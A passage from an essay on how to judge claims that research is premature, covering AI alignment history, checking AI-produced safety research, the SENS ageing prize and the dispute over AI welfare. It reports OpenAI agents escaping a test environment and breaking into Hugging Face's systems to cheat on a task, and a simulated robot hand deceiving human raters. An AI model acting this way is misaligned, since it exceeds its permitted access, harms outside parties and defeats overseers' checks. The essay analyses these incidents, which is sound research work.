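If the clips score 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. If the person picks the second, training lowers the first score and raises the second. The original program then practises on its own to earn high scores. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip. OpenAI's team also spent about two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

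OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, and most chatbots since have used some version of it.

The claim that researchers had nothing to test was already wrong for these problems when Ng gave his interview. The experiments of 2016 and 2017 used video games and simulated robots, and DeepMind had trained a program to play Atari games in 2013. A neutral observer could have noticed the error by asking whether existing programs ever exploited a badly chosen goal. Alexander had already mentioned a program that altered its own test score.

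The value of the early start is harder to judge. A company whose chatbot ignores instructions has a strong commercial reason to train it on people's preferences, so someone would probably have invented the method by now anyway. Ord gave this as one reason for doing most direct work later. The early researchers may have brought the method forward by a few years or a few months.

The objectors were closer to right about the more abstract theory. In 2014 MIRI set out an agenda on questions such as how an ideal reasoner should judge mathematical claims it has no time to prove, and how to design an agent that doesn't resist being corrected. Its researchers found an elegant method for the first problem in 2016, but it is far too slow to use. MIRI began another, mostly unpublished line of research in 2017 and announced in 2020 that this work had largely failed. By January 2024 MIRI judged that alignment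 research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it made policy and public communication its main priorities.

MIRI's verdict is more credible than a rival's would be because it counted against MIRI's own work. But it also fits MIRI's wider view that the problem is extraordinarily hard, and it doesn't show that the theorists started too soon, since they may have chosen the wrong approach or been too few. If they put in about 100 researcher-years, they had only a 50% chance of success under Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem that takes between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years. A LeCun-style objection also fits the facts, since the theorists had to guess what advanced AI would look like, and few of them guessed that it would be a language model.

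### The problem in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Kaplan, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and told its model to look for advanced ways of breaking into computers. The model inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help it cheat on the test. It got in, finished its task and reported the results. Kaplan concludes that the model had no goals of its own. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed test environments.

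They may both be right, but this is very close to the problem that safety researchers described a decade earlier. Alexander's genie does what people say instead of what they mean, and the boat in the lagoon did what its score rewarded. Neither needs a will of its own. Kaplan and LeCun have a reasonable argument against the idea that AI will spontaneously rebel, but it doesn't show that research on badly specified goals was premature.

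In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, a decade of research has produced methods that make AI systems useful, but not ones that would keep a much more capable system safe. That is compatible both with supporters' view that the field badly needed an early start and with objectors' view that the early start achieved little.

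LeCun still thinks the serious work on AI safety can wait. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports that in May 2024, when a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied that people should first have at least a vague idea of how to build AI that could outthink a house cat. Unlike most objectors, he said what should happen before the work starts. But he counts a mental model of the physical world and an ability to plan among a cat's strengths. An AI system can break into a company's computers without a cat's understanding of the physical world, so AI may become dangerous before his condition is met.

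LeCun also expects plenty of warning. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he said in Seoul on October 12, 2026 that AI develops gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take control. If so, engineers can improve AI by trial and error, as they did with aircraft. But that process would still do harm. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview pointing out that thousands of passengers died while airliners were becoming safe.

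A comment on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a post about an argument between LeCun and Yudkowsky, says the most important question for technical experts to debate is how much warning there would be. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from hundreds of podcast interviews. It similarly found that, on extinction, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about what AI could do at the time and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from failures. The paper makes no claim about anyone's motives, and people may not state their real ones, but evidence can at least settle questions about forecasts and causes.

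### Leaving the research to later AI systems

Researchers in 2026 have plenty of systems to test, so the timing objection is now usually that later AI systems should do the research, an argument Ord discussed in 2014. This argument has become much stronger. If AI can advance safety research as it advanced matrix multiplication, a few hours of computing in 2030 may do as much as a year of a researcher's work today.

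OpenAI adopted a plan like this in July 2023. It set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. The two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. LeCun's remark about house cats was a reply to one of those leaders, Jan Leike.

The main reply is that people must first be able to check what the AI systems produce. A computer can check a finished mathematical proof, but no program can yet confirm that a safety plan will work or that a model has no hidden aim. People have to judge these things, and AI systems can learn to fool them. Even in the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the person watching approved because the hand seemed to be holding the object.

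Faster research is no substitute for better checking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI systems propose 100 safety methods, of which 10 work. Human checkers approve 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. They will approve 9 good methods and 27 bad ones, so an approved method has a 25% chance of working. Ten times as many AI systems would produce ten times as many approved methods, but still only 25% would work. If better checks cut the approval rate for bad methods to 3%, the chance would rise to 77%.

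AI can help with the checking too. If a second, independent checker with the same error rates also had to approve each method, the chance would rise from 25% to 50%. But two copies of one model would probably miss the same flaws, in which case the second check would add little. Some safety work is much easier to check than the rest. An AI system can prove that a model cheats by giving one example, but no number of examples can prove that a model never will. So it makes sense to hand the search for faults to AI systems early, and to be much slower to accept their assurance that there are none.

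The AI systems that could speed up safety research could also speed up the development of more capable AI, so waiting for them may not give safety researchers any extra time. Researchers can also switch to better AI tools as they appear, so by the wait calculation, stopping now would save labour but never finish the work sooner. Expecting help from later systems is a good reason to put off tasks that those systems will do easily and that people can check, but not to put off the checks.

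Researchers can already measure how well their checks work by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data, failed. One planted fault and four teams is a small sample, but a few hundred such trials would give a fair idea of how many bad answers people would accept if they handed the research over to AI.

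## Tests a neutral observer can apply

Researchers who plant a fault in an AI model can count how often people find it, because they know the right answer. A funder who hears that a problem is too hard or too early to work on has to decide years before anyone knows whether that's true, and often can't follow the technical argument. The funder can still ask four questions about the argument and five about the person making it. It makes sense to start with the argument, because the objector's motives matter much less once others have something to check.

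### Questions about the argument

An observer can ask the objector what is missing and how far away it is. The American Physical Society's panel answered this so precisely for laser weapons that its opponents could correct one of the figures. Vague objections can also be right, as Sol Spiegelman's to the campaign against cancer was, so an observer should ask for details before rejecting one. Exact figures can also mislead, as Tony Tyson's did when they made LIGO look harder than it was.

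The observer should also ask what finding would change the objector's mind, and when they will look again. The ALPAC committee's report on machine translation gave neither. An event is usually a better answer than a date, because an objector can keep postponing a date. But the event has to come early enough to be useful. Yann LeCun said that urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people should wait for a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat, which may come too late. Some conditions require the result of the research in advance, as when a reviewer will fund work on a treatment's side effects only after someone has shown that it has none.

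An observer can ask whether the objection covers every possible method or only the known ones. To find out, the observer can ask the objector to complete the sentence "Any method would have to...". Lev Landau could have done so for atomic energy in 1934. If the objector can only list failed attempts, the variety of those attempts matters more than their number, because fifty versions of one idea may fail for the same reason. Supporters can abuse this test by pointing out that nobody has ruled out every possible method, but that is also true of antigravity and isn't a reason to fund it.

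The last question about the argument is how much it would cost to start too late. Suppose waiting would save $1 million, but early work would prevent a $50 million loss if the problem arrived ahead of schedule. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance of an early arrival is above 2%. An objector who discusses only the $1 million has left out the possible loss. But if a supporter puts the loss at $1 trillion, the threshold falls to one in a million, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from zero. The same calculation would then justify almost any project with a sufficiently alarming story, so the supporter has to explain why this one deserves the money.

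### Questions about the objector

The most useful test of an objector is whether they hold comparable research to the same standard. A harsh verdict on one project may only mean that the objector judges all research harshly. A double standard, such as demanding cures from the genome project but only published papers from ordinary grants, is harder to explain innocently. Each side will pick a comparison that suits it, so someone else should choose the comparison before hearing the verdict. Even a well-chosen comparison can mislead if the objector knows one of the two subjects much better, since reviewers tend to find more faults in work close to their own.

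Another sign of motivated reasoning, consistent with Kunda's account of it, is that a critic raises a new objection whenever someone answers the old one. Richard Smalley did this in the dispute over assemblers, but his second argument was better than his first, and honest critics often have several reasons. Suppose a project faces three independent obstacles, each with a 50% chance of stopping it, so its chance of success is 12.5%. Removing one obstacle raises that to 25%, and an honest critic will still expect failure. But the critic should become less confident of failure, and an observer can check this by asking the critic at the start to list every objection and say how much each one matters. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who replace their objections are wrong more often than those who don't.

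An observer can test whether the objector knows the work by asking them to describe the best version of it, then asking someone who does that work whether the description is fair. Field's survey of AI experts gives only weak support for considering how well the objector knows the work. Relying on this knowledge is also a problem because the people who know a subject best are often the ones who believe in it. People can reject astrology, for example, without mastering its literature. Mistakes that affect the objector's argument should therefore count for much more than gaps in their reading.

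Private statements can show whether someone believes their own objection, as the tobacco companies' internal documents did. But such documents may take decades to become public. Leaked remarks usually come out sooner, but the leaker chooses which ones to release. People also speculate more freely in private, as Ernest Rutherford may have done when he spoke to a defence official about nuclear transformations. Comparing what someone tells investors, regulators and colleagues is easier, and a large difference is worth asking about.

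Finally, an observer can ask whether the objector would reach the same verdict without knowing whose proposal it was, or if its consequences favoured the other side. Blinding experiments and the work on solution aversion both give reasons to ask. Evidence also suggests that people can partly apply this test to themselves. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment with two new sets of instructions. Asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible made little difference, but asking whether they would have rated the same study the same way if it had produced the opposite result largely removed the bias. It is unknown whether this works on experts with money at stake. Blinding also has drawbacks, because it hides an applicant's track record, and in a small field reviewers may guess whose proposal they are reading.

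### The same questions for supporters

An observer should put each question to supporters of early research too, in a suitable form.

| Subject | What to ask a supporter |
|---|---|
| What is missing | Which step does nobody know how to do, and how would this money help? |
| Changing the verdict | What result would make you stop, and by when? |
| Range of methods | If this method fails, is there still a case for the research? |
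| Timing | What would we lose by doing the same work five years later? |
| Same standard | Would you fund a rival's project on equally thin evidence? |
| Replacement reasons | When a promised benefit doesn't appear, do you promise a different one? |
| Knowledge | Can you state the best objection in a way its author would accept? |
| Private and public | Do you give colleagues the same odds of success that you give funders? |
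| Blind or reversed | Would you back this plan if your own group got none of the money? |

Observers' own opinions can also affect how they judge arguments. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann at University College London, in which participants rated arguments about political claims. Some arguments had good statistical or causal evidence, while others were circular or appealed to tradition. Participants rated the better arguments higher, but agreement with the conclusion affected ratings about three times as much. In the third experiment, some of the arguments were self-contradictory. The left-wing and right-wing versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, yet participants on each side still preferred their own side's version.

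These were political questions, so the ratio may be different for a dispute about research. As a precaution, an observer can still decide in advance what would count as a bad answer, and ask someone with the opposite leaning to judge the same answers separately. If the two disagree about a question, that is the one to investigate further.

### A prize for refuting a plan to end ageing

In 2005 the magazine Technology Review tried to settle a dispute of this kind with a prize. Aubrey de Grey, a researcher at Cambridge, had claimed that the harmful effects of ageing could be eliminated within 25 years, Live Science reported. His plan, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), was to repair the damage that builds up in the body with age. That February, the magazine had published a sceptical profile of him by the physician Sherwin Nuland. In *Aubrey de Grey Responds*, de Grey complained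 that he and Nuland had barely discussed whether the plan was feasible. Nuland had written that others could challenge the science.

The magazine's editor, Jason Pontin, then looked for a working biogerontologist (a scientist who studies the biology of ageing) to refute SENS. According to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*, he hadn't found one by June. In July he offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist with publications on ageing who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The magazine and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had co-founded, each contributed half the money.

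The five judges included Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and the geneticist Craig Venter. They received three entries and announced in July 2006 that none had met the standard. *SENS survives Pontin's challenge* (2006) quotes them as saying that most radical ideas are wrong but that science has to consider new ones fairly. Venter thought that the best entry, by Preston Estep and colleagues, had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but that SENS's proponents "have not made a compelling case for it". Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result* reports that Pontin paid Estep's team the magazine's $10,000 anyway, which they planned to give to a charity that funds research on ageing.

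The standard made the result almost uninformative. A judge could reasonably have called SENS worth debating whether they thought it had a 1% or a 50% chance of working, so a funder could not use the result to decide whether to support the plan. The result was still useful as publicity. In remarks that Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result* reproduces, de Grey said many people had concluded that some critics had been unwise to be so outspoken.

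In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006), Estep's team explained that they hadn't tried to prove SENS wrong, because an untested plan that mixes real science with speculation is extremely difficult to disprove. They argued instead that it was pseudoscience, mainly because accepted evidence contradicted its key claims and de Grey had misrepresented and misunderstood the science. If the charges against de Grey are true, they are a good reason not to take his word for anything, but they don't show that repairing the damage of ageing is impossible.

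The judges had little stake in research on ageing, but Estep complained that none of them had relevant expertise, and he gave an example of what they might have missed. De Grey had written that only one of the studies the critics cited had measured a certain age-related change in gene activity at three or more ages, and that it suggested the change slowed down. Estep replied that the study's graphs showed an increase at every age in normal mice and a plateau only in mutant mice, and that another cited study covered human twins of many ages. Estep says the judges' summary mentioned none of this. The panel could have hired an expert for an afternoon to check the graphs.

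A better prize might have asked for the strongest reason to doubt one part of the plan and a cheap experiment that could show who was right. Doctors still can't reverse ageing in people, but de Grey's 25 years don't run out until about 2031.

### Letting opponents design the test

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a decisive test together (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Both sides have to say what would count as evidence before they see any. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies with 6,181 Americans that tested three rival ideas about how political ideology relates to rigid beliefs. The researchers registered their plans in advance and found only very small effects, which weakens strong claims about either side.

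The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. Its 22 participants were divided between people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group were all experts in relevant subjects, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They read each other's arguments, discussed them, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity.

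| | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | About 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | About 0.1% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence that is about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A few weeks of discussion rarely produce evidence that strong.

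Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. So even if both groups are honest, they will probably still disagree in 2030.

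The two groups were much closer on the long term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result. The long-term question covered more outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being, so it isn't directly comparable with the one about 2100. But the answers suggest that much of the dispute was about timing. A sceptic who gives 30% has no reason to call the subject a fantasy, though they might reasonably want to postpone most of the research.

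The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the 22 participants can't show how experts in general would respond. The collaboration also failed if the aim was agreement. But I think it was more useful to an outsider than the SENS prize, because it produced a list of questions, with dates attached, that each side had said would matter.

### Suleyman on AI welfare

The dispute over AI welfare is ongoing, so nobody can judge it with hindsight. In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman used the words "premature" and "dangerous" about model welfare as a moral principle, and about the prediction that some AI systems would soon qualify for moral consideration. The version that the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) printed in September was clearer: "Applying this principle would be both premature and dangerous." But people often describe him as saying this about research on AI welfare. AiNews' *Industry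 Reacts to Microsoft’s Warning on ‘Seemingly Conscious AI’*, for example, reported that he had called it potentially dangerous to study AI consciousness directly.

By November 2025 he did object to the research, and no longer because of its timing. *They're Not Conscious And They Can't Be* (Mukesh, 2025) reports that he told CNBC that AIs aren't conscious, so it would be "absurd" to investigate the question. eWeek's *Microsoft's AI Chief Rejects Robot Consciousness Hype* (2025) quotes him from the same interview: "I don't think that is work that people should be doing".

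TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports his latest position. Asked on a podcast whether Microsoft would protect its models' feelings as Anthropic does, he said, "No. Not while I'm around." He called efforts to protect model welfare "completely misguided" and "very dangerous", arguing that a model would become extremely hard to control if its developers told it during training that they would consider its feelings. Lichtenberg's *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (2026) reports that he said on December 7, 2026, that AI can suffer only if it has a "biologically instantiated pain network". In the remarks reported in these two articles, he still warns of danger but no longer uses the word "premature".

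The claim that research is too early needs a separate answer from claims that it is harmful. In 2025 Suleyman said that there was no evidence of conscious AI and that the science of detecting it was in its infancy. Those are good reasons not to give AI systems legal rights yet, but poor reasons not to do the research that would develop the science.

Most of the harms he claims would come from activities other than the research. Delusions and political conflict would come from people believing that AI is conscious, and the loss of control would come from how companies train their models. A laboratory can look for something like pain inside a model without telling the model that it matters. The research could still contribute to these harms, because publishing it may encourage believers and later models may learn from it. But someone worried about this could ask for limits on training and publicity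 without opposing the research.

Caviola (2025) answers the objection about timing in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, arguing that researchers should study now how people will respond to AI that seems sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or suffering. Surveys taken today provide a baseline, repeated surveys show which opinions last, and an early start gives a new field time to develop experts and methods. This research doesn't require a way to detect consciousness and would be useful even if AI can never suffer. It would also help with Suleyman's main worry in 2025, how the public would react.

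Caviola says that people who wrongly think AI is sentient may waste resources on it or oppose safety measures they see as "brainwashing", while people who wrongly think it isn't may cause suffering on an enormous scale. AiNews reports that Larissa Schiavo of Eleos AI, a group that studies AI welfare, says people can work on welfare and safety at the same time.

### Running the tests on both sides

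Suleyman does well on the question of what is missing because he makes specific claims that other people can dispute. In September 2026, he argued that language models lack the drive to survive and stay stable that is generally thought to give rise to feelings. He has since added that they also lack a pain network.

He does much worse on the test of what would change his mind. In 2025 he said he would be very open to shifting his opinion. But at the December event, when the journalist Jeremy Kahn brought up research on internal patterns that work something like pain, he replied that there was "no manifestation of that vector in biology", Lichtenberg reports. By that standard, nothing inside an ordinary computer could ever count as evidence. He could still change his mind if scientists showed that consciousness doesn't need a living body. He also accepts that the science of consciousness isn't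 settled, so it can't be absurd to investigate. In a November 2026 essay he even demanded that anyone with evidence of conscious AI disclose it to the public immediately, according to 虎嗅's *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026), but finding that evidence would require research.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes a narrower objection than Suleyman's. It also opposes giving AI the rights of a person, and argues that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their design. It doesn't rule out artificial consciousness altogether, so its argument clearly needs review whenever the design changes. Suleyman's objection covers every machine that isn't alive, so it needs stronger evidence.

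On the harm that delay could cause, he concentrates on what would happen if people wrongly treated AI as conscious. He also says that anything that can suffer deserves moral protection, so by his own standard it would be a serious mistake to overlook an AI that can suffer. He may think that mistake is too unlikely to matter, but then his argument depends on how unlikely it is, and he gives no figure in these statements.

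The 2025 essay shows some sign of a double standard. In it, he called his own ideas about "seemingly conscious AI" highly speculative but still said that work on how to avoid building it "must start now". He can fairly reply that anyone can observe whether an AI seems conscious, while nobody can directly observe whether it is. That explains why his preferred work is easier, but not why nobody should attempt the harder work.

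His reasons have changed since 2025, when he wrote mainly about delusions and social division. The argument about control became prominent in September 2026, after Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, the document it uses in training, in January and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The new argument therefore looks more like a response to those events than a replacement for one that had failed. It isn't well supported yet. The agents at Hugging Face came from OpenAI, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's kind of training makes models harder to control. Researchers could test that by training two copies of a model, one with the constitution's passages about welfare and one without, and comparing how often each resists correction.

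He evidently knows Anthropic's constitution well, since he quotes it by page number and published a marked-up copy. He was less accurate about Claude. Lichtenberg reports that he described it as able to leave a conversation if it feels offended or upset, but Anthropic says the feature is for rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse. No known private statement of his contradicts his public ones, though few people would be in a position to know.

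Microsoft has an obvious interest in the answer, because companies that build AI have "nothing to answer for" if it can never be conscious, as a commentary in Fortune (2025) put it. But Anthropic has the same interest and takes the opposite position. Suleyman also urges companies not to build AI that seems conscious, which might rule out some profitable companion products. Microsoft's interest is a reason to check his claims carefully, and the checks above reveal faults that would be just as serious if he had no stake in the answer.

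Supporters of welfare research pass some of these tests more easily. Caviola described the harm of wrongly attributing sentience to AI, including the danger to safety, before Suleyman wrote his essay about control. This is good evidence that Caviola knows the other side's case. Caviola also admits that progress in understanding sentience has been limited.

Like Suleyman, supporters of the research have trouble saying what would change their minds. If a small chance of consciousness is enough to justify concern, and nobody can show that the chance is zero, the concern could last forever. Supporters should say what result would lead them to spend less on a given kind of model, and whether they would apply the same standard to crabs and insects, which may be more likely than a language model to have feelings.

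Suleyman's best criticism is of treating what models say about themselves as evidence of consciousness. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls questions about Claude's consciousness deeply uncertain, so Claude's expressions of uncertainty show only that the training worked. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* makes a similar point about values, noting that Anthropic encourages Claude to think of its values as its own even though the company put them there. Supporters who rely on models' self-reports fail this check. Those who study models' internal workings have a better reply, but they need to say in advance which patterns would count as evidence and look for the same patterns in systems that nobody thinks can feel.

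The case against waiting is also stronger for some kinds of research than for others. A survey of what people believe in 2026 can't be done in 2035. Delay would do less damage to research on today's models, because developers can keep copies of them and examine them later with better tools. Waiting would still do harm if models are suffering in the meantime, and the research is meant to find out whether they are.

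Supporters have interests too. Researchers gain a new field, and Anthropic may gain a reputation for conscience or for building unusually advanced models. Anthropic also loses some users by [banning] those who are persistently cruel to its models. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the possible gain in reputation or the loss of users matters more to it.

"Premature" is a good objection to giving AI systems rights now, but a weak one to studying whether they might need them. The danger of training a model to think about its own welfare is plausible enough to test soon. Neither conclusion depends on whether Suleyman or Anthropic is sincere.

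### Whether the tests work together

No study appears to have measured how well these nine questions work as a set. Judging proposals blind has the strongest evidence, because experiments have tested it directly, including the four studies in *Of preferences and priors*. Support for most of the others comes from memorable historical cases or from experiments on political opinions.

Adding up the answers could mislead an observer if the tests overlap. Suppose sound objections pass each test 70% of the time, unsound ones pass 40% of the time, and the observer starts with a 50% chance that the objection is sound. Passing one test raises that chance to 64%, and passing nine independent tests would raise it to over 99%. But a fluent expert with a bad argument may pass all nine just by arguing well. If the tests measured only that skill, the chance would still be 64% after all nine. Until someone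 measures the overlap, it is safer to treat a bad answer as a reason to ask more questions than to score the objector out of nine.

A study could check these tests against objections that people published before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers would remove the names, ask people who don't know what happened to apply the tests, and see whether the objections that passed were right more often. The mathematical problems resolved in 2026 would be a good source, because many experts had written about why they were hard, and other problems of the same age are still open for comparison. Even a large study would miss the objections that stopped research altogether.
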